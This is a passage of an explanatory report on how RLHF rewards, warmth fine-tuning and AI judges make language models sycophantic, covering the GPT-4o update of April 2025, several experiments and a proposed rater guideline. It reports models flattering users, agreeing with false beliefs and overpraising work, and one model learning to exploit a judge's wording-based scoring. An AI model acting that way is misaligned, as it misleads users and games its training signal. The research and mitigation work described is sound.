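The paper's proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The aim is modest: the trained policy should agree no more often than the base policy did. Of all the policies that meet this limit, the right penalty produces the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result. Its size is:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

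The terms m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β × reward) for agreeing and correcting answers. Applied to inflation in the grant example, the formula gives a penalty of 0.5 at any pressure. This exactly cancels the advantage, so the inflated share stays at its original 30%. Since a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average.

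*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) describes an experiment in which a chat model commented on 300 poems that users said they liked or disliked. The researchers generated up to 32 comments for each request and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. As the number of comments grew, the user's opinion had more influence on how positive the chosen comment was. The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations, to score sycophancy. When they subtracted that score from the reward, the user's opinion had less influence as the number of comments grew.

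Papadatos and Freedman caution that probes can be brittle, and the method needs access to the reward model's internals. They also measured how positive the feedback sounded, not whether the poem deserved it.

A penalty on inflation would need a reliable detector of overstatement, which is harder to build than a detector of agreement with the user. Detecting agreement means comparing the answer with the user's message, which is difficult when the user only hints at a belief. Detecting overstatement means comparing the answer with the evidence, which is sometimes unavailable. A developer could supply the acceptance rate of a funder that publishes it, but nobody has an equivalent figure for a short story sent to a local magazine.

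Gaps in the detector also matter more as pressure increases. Suppose 20% of the base policy's answers overstate the odds with a number and 10% do it in words, such as "You have a strong application". Both kinds earn an extra 0.5 in reward, but the detector catches only the numbers, and the developer sets the penalty at 0.5. At a pressure of 4, numerical overstatement falls to 12% of answers while verbal overstatement rises to 45%. Total inflation rises from 30% to 57% even though the detected rate falls.

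Reflection had a similar problem when training its model to acknowledge its limits. It first sorted answers into five grades, much like those in OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec. The AI judge inferred confidence from an answer's wording, and the model learned to exploit this. Reflection switched to three outcomes (correct, declined and wrong) and tightened the judge's instructions. A detector that looked for overstatement in an answer's wording could be exploited in the same way.

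### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known public case of a reward signal making an assistant too agreeable is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains which signals had changed.

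OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

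The amplification formula shows how a change of weights could have such an effect. OpenAI did not publish its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary signal scores inflated answers 0.3 lower than accurate ones, and user feedback scores them 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, inflated answers score 0.14 lower overall, and at a pressure of 4 their share falls from 30% to 20%. If the two signals have equal weight, inflated answers score 0.1 higher overall and their share rises from 30% to 39%, even though neither signal's preference has changed.

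Thumbs-up ratings also come from the person who asked the question, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most bias. But users give these ratings without a guideline, so the episode is evidence about how feedback is weighted, not about rules on tone.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem, and none of them tracked sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. The users' approval was weak reassurance, since a model trained partly on thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test of whether users like it.

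Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a launch even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, for some releases, to let volunteers try a model early. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to revise how it used feedback, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction.

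By August 2025 OpenAI had also changed the reward. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy during training, using conversations representative of real use, and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for gpt-5-main, its successor as the fast everyday model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

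Those figures suggest that a direct penalty can work at commercial scale, although GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. They do not show whether GPT-5's forecasts were more accurate than GPT-4o's, because a test for sycophancy can miss an overly optimistic forecast.

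## What experiments on warm and sycophantic models show

A developer can also make a model warmer without a reward model, by training it directly on examples of warm answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did this with five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, April 2026). They then counted the models' factual mistakes to test whether a change meant to affect only tone also affects content.

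### Training on warmer answers

The researchers took 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer while preserving their exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. The first step of RLHF uses the same kind of training.

To check that the models had become warmer, the researchers used an automatic measure of whether a reply sounds more like a friend or mentor than a stranger or examiner. Human ratings confirmed the difference. The researchers then asked each warm model and its original version questions with known answers, 125 about conspiracy theories and 500 of each other type.

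| Type of question | Rise in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers estimated that warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.43 percentage points.

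The researchers also added a remark from the user to each question. When the remark expressed sadness, the gap in error rate between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When it expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.24 points. Happiness, anger and closeness made no significant difference. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion.

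The result for sadness is relevant to questions about a user's prospects because people often ask such questions after a setback. One of the sad remarks was "This past month has been one disappointment after another", which a grant applicant with several rejections might well write.

A warm model could also make mistakes when the user had expressed no belief. In an example from the university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), a user asks whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model answers yes and calls the evidence overwhelming, while the warm model answers that there are "lots of differing opinions".

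### Why the headline figure is 10 to 30 points

The paper's abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, yet the average on plain questions was only 7.43. The higher figures come from particular models and situations. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), breaks the results down by model, although some figures changed slightly before publication. This table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost:

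| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

Only Mistral-Small lost more than 10 points of accuracy on plain questions. A user's sadness increased the loss in three of the five models, while GPT-4o and Mistral-Small lost less accuracy when the user was sad than when the question came with no remark.

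The press release says the warm models made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which describes a relative increase rather than a rise in percentage points. A model whose error rate goes from 10% to 17% makes 70% more mistakes, though the rise is only 7 percentage points. Relative to each task's original error rate, the average increase was about 60%.

### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks.

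The first check was for a general loss of ability. Warm models did about as well as the originals on a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge and a set of school maths problems, and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was Llama-8B, which fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on these standard tests would have missed most of the damage. This may be because multiple-choice questions leave a model little room to comfort anyone, but the researchers did not establish which features of a task bring out the errors.

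Warm answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The adjustment may be incomplete, because a warm answer uses some of its length for reassurance and may contain fewer facts than a plain answer of the same length. The AI judge was told to accept an answer if any part of it matched the correct one, so an answer with fewer facts could score lower.

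For the third check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions tested. Fine-tuning alone does not explain the loss of accuracy. But the cold answers were also more concise and direct, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of warmth.

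Finally, the researchers instructed three unmodified models to be warm. Accuracy often fell again, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. The largest were 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B, both when users stated a false belief.

### Whether the rewriting changed only tone

Ibrahim and colleagues intended to change only the tone of the replies, but they compared just 50 of the rewrites with the originals. The instructions in their preprint asked GPT-4o to preserve every fact while also "providing sincere reassurance and encouragement". That request is as ambiguous as a guideline that asks for encouraging answers, and GPT-4o could have met it with a forecast such as "I'm sure it will work out". If some rewrites contained such forecasts, the models were learning new content as well as a new tone.

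An instruction to make answers warmer led to models that made more factual errors, even though it explicitly said to keep the facts unchanged.

The experiment involved no raters, preference pairs or reward model, so it does not show that raters would have the same effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons for the link between warmth and error, but tested neither. Models may have learned it from human writing, in which people often soften hard truths to be kind, or raters in earlier training may have rewarded warmth over correctness.

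The researchers also didn't measure calibration. Suppose an original model states 80% confidence in its answers and gets 80% of them right, while its warm version gets only 73% right. The warm model is still well calibrated if it lowers its stated confidence to 73%, but overconfident if it continues to state 80%. The researchers recorded only whether answers were correct, so their results fit both cases.

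The extra errors were also not necessarily inflated claims. A wrong answer to a trivia question is no more favourable to the user than the right one. A wrong medical answer could be too hopeful or too alarming, and the researchers did not separate the two.

### Whether raters prefer agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had already studied whether raters reward pleasing answers. They examined 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness data that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices.

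With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. An answer with a 6-point advantage wins 56% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.24 in the Bradley-Terry model. That is half the gap in the grant example, but strong enough training could still amplify it.

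Sharma and colleagues also asked five then-current AI assistants for feedback on maths solutions, arguments and poems. The assistants were more positive about the same text when the user said they had written it or liked it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. This bias increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Anthropic's Claude 2, but it was already present when that stage began, so earlier training had probably contributed.

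A larger study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), has since found that raters' preference for agreement is weak and uneven. The study used an AI judge to score how far each answer sided with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also classified the user's claim, since agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophancy. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

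| Source of the preferences | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena visitors | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the overall preference for agreement came from cases where the user's claim was valid. When the claim was invalid, Arena visitors still strongly favoured the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

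Unsupported claims that users make about themselves are the category closest to a person's prospects. Only Community Alignment had enough of these to analyse, and its raters leaned against the more agreeable answer by 7.7 points, a welcome sign that some raters resist flattering a user's self-image. The three collections differ in their raters, questions and models as well as their instructions, so comparing them can't show what changing the instructions would do.

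Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to testing that with an AI judge in place of raters. They trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores, using one set of criteria that rewarded "supportiveness" and another that rewarded its opposite. The model trained to be supportive agreed inappropriately 5.98 percentage points more often. But they had picked supportiveness as one of 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy. Another AI model wrote the criteria, which included rewarding answers that "validate their views", so the request for support had already become a request for agreement.

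### Affirming answers in a warm or neutral tone

Most of this evidence does not separate tone from content, but Cheng and colleagues did so in the final version of their study of social sycophancy. Science published it in March 2026, with an additional experiment and 2,405 participants in total.

They first measured how often 11 models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. Models did so 49% more often than people, on average. That figure seems to be a gap in percentage points, since it matches the average of the results for three sets of prompts:

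- On general requests for advice, models affirmed the user 48 points more often than people, who did so 39% of the time.
- On Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong, models affirmed the author 51% of the time. The human rate was zero because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict.
- On statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal actions, models affirmed the action 47% of the time.

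In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a personal conflict and read an AI reply. The reply either affirmed their behaviour or said they were in the wrong, and its style was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The design is the same as for the four grant answers, except that the replies vary in approval instead of in forecast.

Affirming replies scored about 0.64 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. Tone did not significantly affect quality ratings or how far the replies convinced people that they were in the right. LMArena's analysis found that voters preferred enthusiastic answers, but it could not vary tone separately from content.

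For a developer considering a tone rule, the result is evidence against a strong halo effect from warmth, but it also suggests that a kind tone won't make up for bad news. If raters behave like these participants, the warm 20% answer could still lose to either of the 70% answers. A clear guideline and an acceptance rate to check might still help raters choose the accurate answer.

In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic version trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. The conversations lasted only eight rounds. Dana Calacci, a Pennsylvania State University researcher who was not involved in the experiment, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse over longer use, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

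### Praise for ordinary work

Praise can be a matter of tone or content. "Well done for getting this finished" is a kindness, while "this is a stronger proposal than most" is a claim that may be false. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measure how far a model's praise exceeds what the work deserves:

excess praise = praise given − praise warranted, or zero if that is negative

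The amount of praise warranted depends on the quality of the work and on what one would expect from that user. Praise for simple arithmetic is reasonable for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. The researchers estimated the formula's weights from their own judgements of 1,000 answers, then applied the formula to four models.

Excessive praise appeared in 12% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32% from DeepSeek V4 Flash, with the other two models in between. It was rare on questions with a definite answer. Claude overpraised users in 0.3% of answers on chemistry and 1.3% on economics, but in 41.9% on moral reasoning, where the rates for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek were 53.9% and 67.7%. Models most often exaggerated how insightful or original a contribution was.

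Praise was also a poor guide to merit. The researchers divided GPT-5.4's answers into ten groups by how much praise the user deserved. Users in the top group deserved nearly 200 times as much praise as those in the bottom group but received only about four times as much. Asking "What do you think?" made excessive praise more common in all four models, and for Qwen3 30B the rate rose from 20.4% to 37.7%. People who want to know whether their proposal is good are likely to ask something similar.

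Whether praise is excessive is partly a matter of taste. Two experienced schoolteachers, who received a definition of praise but no training in the method, agreed only moderately with the researchers (an average of 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The measure also combines kind remarks with inflated assessments, so it cannot show how much of the excess was false.

Excessive praise could easily lead to an inflated forecast, since an applicant told that an ordinary proposal is unusually insightful may reasonably conclude that its chances are better than 20%. But Vennemeyer and colleagues did not ask the models for a forecast, and none of the other experiments described here compared what models told users about their health, business or applications with what later happened. Cho and Koshiyama asked for probabilities, but their score could not distinguish optimism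 from pessimism.

Researchers could measure this with past applications whose results they have but the models do not. They would ask a warm model and its original version for each applicant's chances, then compare the average forecasts with the actual success rate. If 20% of the applications succeeded, and the original model's forecasts averaged 22% and the warm model's 31%, warmth training would have made the forecasts nine percentage points more optimistic on average.

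### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

The warm 20% answer is both kind and accurate, so warmth doesn't require a model to get facts wrong. One could object that Ibrahim and colleagues found a flaw in one simple training method, which a developer with better methods could avoid. They partly accept this, since they do not claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect, and they note that commercial developers may balance warmth and accuracy better.

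Some of their own results support the objection. According to the preprint, when the researchers simply instructed Llama-70B to be warm, its accuracy on plain questions rose by 4.4 points. Its accuracy never fell when the user stated no false belief, even if the user was sad. It fell by 3.7 points when the user was both sad and mistaken. The same instruction lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief. The effect of warmth on accuracy therefore depends heavily on the model.

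Newer models also differ widely in how readily they agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88%. Giving a model a short profile of the user raised every model's rate, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Some Claude models had rates close to zero, although Anthropic says it wants Claude to have a warm relationship with users. The researchers did not measure warmth, so these results don't show whether the models with the lowest rates were also warm.

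This evidence suggests that developers can make models both warm and accurate, but it doesn't suggest that this will happen without deliberate effort. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding both qualities together, or training models on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. They did not test either approach.

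## When the rater is a language model

To get a label from an AI judge, a developer sends it the user's question, the answers and a written prompt. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes two such prompts. In the first, the judge has to decide which of two answers is more factually accurate, explain its choice briefly, and end with A, B or C, where C means a tie. In the second, it has to score helpfulness from 1 to 5, based on qualities such as relevance, depth and practical use. A program can then read the final letter or number and store it as the label.

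Adding a rule about encouragement to such a prompt takes one sentence, and the judge then receives that sentence with every pair it labels.

### One reading for every label

Human raters can disagree about what "encouraging" means, and in the earlier example only a third of them took it as a request for good news. A single AI judge is more likely to apply one reading throughout. If it takes the word to mean a kind manner, it still chooses the warm 70% answer over the warm 20% answer in 30% of pairs. If it takes the word to mean good news, it might choose the 70% answer in 97% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the inflated answer would then score about 3.5 points higher than the 20% answer, compared with 0.13 points for the mixed group of people.

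This uniformity also makes the mistake easier to fix. A developer who notices it can rewrite one sentence and relabel the whole dataset, which would be slow and expensive with human raters.

AI judges vary somewhat because their output is partly random. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict, though the answers were deliberately close in quality. A majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run majority about 95% of the time.

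Voting across repeated runs removes random variation, but not a misreading that recurs in every run. Comparing different judge models is more likely to expose such a misreading. Yagubyan's two judge models reached different majority verdicts on seven of the 29 pairs, even though they came from the same company.

### Scoring two qualities at once

A developer could ask the judge to score encouragement and accuracy separately, but this helps only if one score doesn't influence the other. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) reports an early test in which GPT-4 scored news summaries for four qualities in a single response. Its scores for coherence (how well the sentences worked together) and consistency (whether the summary matched the facts in the article) had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

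A language model writes its response piece by piece, so a score it has already written can influence the next one. Stureborg and colleagues call this an anchoring effect. When GPT-3.5 scored coherence third or fourth instead of first, its coherence scores correlated less strongly with the experts' (0.36 or 0.37, down from 0.40). But anchoring may not explain the whole gap between GPT-4 and people. The experts rated most summaries as highly consistent, and scores that hardly vary tend to correlate weakly with other scores.

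*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a newer study of 12 judges scoring student essays, found a smaller problem. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so some correlation between scores for different qualities is legitimate. The study measured "residual halo", the correlation that remains after a statistical model has accounted for an essay's overall quality. The judges averaged 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49. One group of trained human raters had almost none (0.00 to 0.07), while another had up to about 0.26. The judges therefore separated the qualities less well than the first group and about as well as the second.

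Neither study included warmth, but both suggest that AI judges have something like the human halo effect. One precaution is to ask about each criterion in a separate request, so that an encouragement score can't anchor a later accuracy score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this by default. But the judge still receives the whole answer each time, so a warm opening could affect its accuracy score.

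### Reversing the criterion

A developer who adds a rule to the prompt also assumes that the judge will apply it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* by reversing the meaning of the criteria. They took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by clinicians, and collected answers from the models Gemma and Llama. A third model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether each answer met a criterion. Another model then rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite, and Qwen judged the same answer again.

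| Qwen's two verdicts | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

An answer that meets a criterion should fail the opposite one, yet Qwen usually gave the same verdict on both, and that verdict was almost always a fail. Some of these fails may have been correct, because an answer that never mentions a dose meets neither "gives the right dose" nor "gives the wrong dose".

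In a second test, Bagaria and colleagues had a model write two answers for each of 493 criteria, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to break it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of cases, and did the reverse in 17.8%. The researchers inspected the answers, but some may still not have met or broken the criterion as intended. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small model, and stronger judges may follow criteria more closely.

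If other judges have the same weakness, a rule about tone may have less effect than its author intends, and so may a rule about truth that the developer adds to correct it. A judge given the instruction "Prefer the more encouraging answer, but never reward an inflated claim" may apply only half of it. If it applies neither half, it will choose according to its existing preferences, and the AI judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose sycophantic answers more often than people did.

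Criteria do affect a judge's scores, at least in part. The supportiveness criteria that Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave a judge changed the model trained on its scores. But a rule's wording is a poor guide to how strong its effect will be, so developers have to measure the effect of each rule.

### Tone is easier to judge than overstatement

An AI judge may apply a rule about tone more reliably than one about accuracy, because it can assess tone from the answer alone, whereas accuracy often depends on facts outside it. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the empathy of different answers to the same question, then compared their ratings with those of AI judges. GPT-4o agreed with people about which of two answers was more empathetic 78% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 80%. Both were less reliable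 when the difference was subtle.

Overstatement seems to be harder to detect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, had seven AI judges grade whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. The researchers then made small edits to the claims. Some edits made a claim broader or more definite, which three people checked independently, while others changed only the style, format or word order. For each judge, the researchers set a cut-off that kept its verdict the same for at least 90% of the harmless edits. This table shows how often the verdict changed:

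| Edit to the claim | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | 37.9% |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Harmless changes | 5.5% |

The intensifier and hedge edits are the most relevant to forecasts expressed in words. Together, they could turn "You may have a chance" into "You have a strong chance". The judges reacted to each type less than a quarter of the time. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reacted to half of the edits that made a claim more definite, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, reacted to 9%.

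These results concern scientific claims, and several of the judges were small, inexpensive models. A judge might easily catch a jump from 20% to 70% if the prompt included the funder's acceptance rate. But a judge that reliably rewards encouragement and misses most verbal overstatement would favour inflated answers that also sounded warmer, even with a truth rule in its prompt.

### Different words for the same rule

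Rewording a prompt can change a judge's verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. Yagubyan wrote two equivalent prompts, one beginning "You are an impartial judge" and the other asking for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and giving step-by-step instructions. Two judges each assessed answers to ten questions, running each prompt 20 times per question. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in five of the 20 comparisons. The test was small, and the answers were close in quality, which made changes more likely.

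If a developer adds a sentence about encouragement to the rater's instructions and some verdicts change, the sentence's meaning may not be the cause, because a neutral sentence might have changed some verdicts too. Changes that consistently favour the more hopeful answer would be better evidence that the meaning mattered.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a method to make judges less sensitive to wording. A model first converts the criteria into a fixed checklist. The judge applies this checklist to every text, supporting its decisions with evidence from that text. Finally, a statistical adjustment brings the scores into line with a sample of human scores.

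In tests on essays, summaries and other texts, RULERS' agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable when the criteria were paraphrased or reordered. Agreement generally changed more for methods that relied directly on the original text of the criteria, although the difference was smaller when the criteria were short and clear.

A checklist can also contain a mistake. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that vague criteria may lead to a vague checklist. If the model turned "encouraging" into "emphasises the user's chances of success", the judge would apply that reading to every answer. The developer could at least catch this by reading the checklist before labelling began.

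### Rewarding empathy and measuring accuracy

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that changing a judge's criteria can, through its labels, change the behaviour of the model trained on them. Shi and colleagues came closest to testing whether asking a judge for warmth makes the trained model less accurate.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 3,000 prompts in which people described emotional situations. The model wrote a short analysis of the person's feelings and then a reply, and another model, GLM-4-9B, judged both. Its empathy score covered how well the analysis captured the person's point of view, how warmly the reply was worded, and whether the reply met the person's unspoken needs. The judge also scored general quality, including accuracy, but this score had half the weight and the judge had no correct answer to check against.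 These scores, with a penalty for very long replies, served directly as the reward.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling replies (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Trivia | 35% | 29% |
| Honesty under pressure | 26% | 20% |
| Common falsehoods | 77% | 77% |
| Medical knowledge | 61% | 63% |

The model became more empathetic and did worse at trivia, but it stayed about as accurate on questions about common falsehoods and medicine. The trivia test required an exact match with the expected answer, so a change in phrasing could explain part of the fall. The model also did worse on the honesty test, by seven or eight questions out of only 125. Shi and colleagues ran the training once, on one model, and did not train a second version with a judge that ignored empathy.

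That missing comparison matters because their other experiments suggest that training on conversations can reduce accuracy whatever the tone. They trained three models on ChatGPT conversations, once with the original replies and once with warmer versions. The original replies often reduced accuracy as much as the warmer ones, or more. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on common falsehoods, for example, fell by nine points in both cases. This complicates the finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that warm training reduced accuracy more than cold training.

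Even with a comparison run, the experiment would provide little evidence about inflated forecasts. Replies to emotional messages may contain few facts for an accuracy score to penalise, and none of the tests required the trained model to estimate a user's chances.

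## Writing and testing guidelines that keep tone and accuracy apart

A developer can ask for encouraging answers without asking for inflated ones by specifying what an answer may be encouraging about. The instruction "prefer encouraging answers" leaves that decision to each rater or AI judge.

### The rule before and after

The rewritten rule below is a new proposal. It does not come from any developer's guideline, and nobody has tested it.

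> Before: Prefer encouraging answers.

> After: Prefer encouraging answers. An answer may encourage the user about their effort, options and next steps, but not about the odds or the facts. An honest low estimate is not a tone fault. A caveat is a fault only if it is irrelevant or repeated.

The sentence about effort, options and next steps is meant to stop raters from treating good news as encouragement. The sentence about low estimates protects answers like the warm one that gives 20% from raters who find the number discouraging. The last sentence protects statements such as "This funder rejects four applications in five", which raters might penalise under a rule against preachiness.

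Here is how much credit for encouragement each of the four grant answers would earn:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Warm 20% | Yes for its manner, no for its message | Yes |
| Plain 20% | No | No, but the low figure is not a fault |
| Warm 70% | Yes for both | Yes, for the opening only |
| Plain 70% | No for its manner, yes for its message | No |

Under the new rule, the forecast does not affect the tone rating. The two warm answers tie on tone, as do the two plain ones, so the rater has to choose within each pair on accuracy. The rule therefore works only if the guideline also puts truth before tone, as OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluations of InstructGPT did. With both rules, the warm 20% answer ranks first, the plain 20% answer second, and the two 70% answers last.

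Raters will also need examples, because many encouraging sentences contain a claim. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a template from a company that supplies people to train AI models, recommends tables of good and bad examples and a running list of raters' questions. For the grant applicant, such a table might begin like this:

| Counts as encouragement | Does not count |
|---|---|
| "You've put a lot of work into this." | "The reviewers will be impressed by this." |
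| "If they turn it down, you can ask for the reviewers' comments." | "If they turn it down, you'll get it next year." |
| "It's worth asking a past winner to read the draft." | "With a bit of polish, this is a safe bet." |

The caveat rule also has a borderline case. If an answer gives a 20% chance and adds that the funder rejects four applications in five, a strict rater could call the second statement a repetition, but the applicant also learns from it where the estimate came from. The guideline could settle this with an example that allows an answer to state a figure once and explain it once.

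The new rule could also make raters too suspicious of good news. If another funder accepts 80% of applications, "You have a very good chance" is accurate, and raters should reward it for that. A rater who has learned to distrust optimism might prefer an answer that says 40%. That would also be a calibration error, and any test of the rule should check for it.

### Two boxes do not guarantee two judgements

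A developer could also give tone and accuracy separate boxes on the rating form. There is some evidence that separate questions produce more consistent labels. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness labels and 66.53% of safety labels when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single preference covering both. In an inspection of a tenth of the work, the approval rate was at least 90% for the separate labels and below 80% for the single ones.

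But a rater can score both tone and accuracy from a single impression. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers overlooked errors in assertive answers even though they were marking specific types of error rather than overall quality.

School marking offers a cleaner demonstration. In *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021) prepared two versions of each of four English essays by secondary-school students. The versions differed only in spelling and punctuation, with about one error per 100 words in one and about seven in the other. They are matched pairs like the grant answers, except that they vary spelling and punctuation instead of warmth.

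Jansen and colleagues asked 51 trainee teachers to mark four essays each, two with few spelling errors and two with many. Although the teachers scored spelling on its own scale, they also gave the error-filled essays lower scores on five of the six scales that spelling should not have affected. On a four-level scale, the average score for how well a student supported their arguments fell from 2.84 to 2.64, although the arguments were the same. The exception was the scale for a clear introduction and conclusion. The researchers suggest that this was easier to judge in isolation because the teachers had to look at only two parts of the text.

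A second experiment, with 66 trainee teachers, tested whether a warning would reduce the halo effect. Before marking, a randomly chosen group read that research had found that spelling errors strongly influence teachers when they assess text quality. The others read a general request to be balanced and fair. The specific warning reduced the halo effect on three of the six scales, including support for arguments, but did not remove it. A sentence telling raters that a warm opening can make a forecast seem more credible would be easy to add, but this result suggests that it would be only a partial remedy.

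The design of the form can add to the problem. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, examined a writing test taken by about 87,000 schoolchildren a year in Western Australia. About 200 trained raters scored each story on nine criteria, most of which had the same number of levels. Total scores bunched around 9, 18 and 27 because raters often gave a child the same score on all or nearly all of the criteria.

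This looked like a halo effect, and the researchers tried three repairs in turn:

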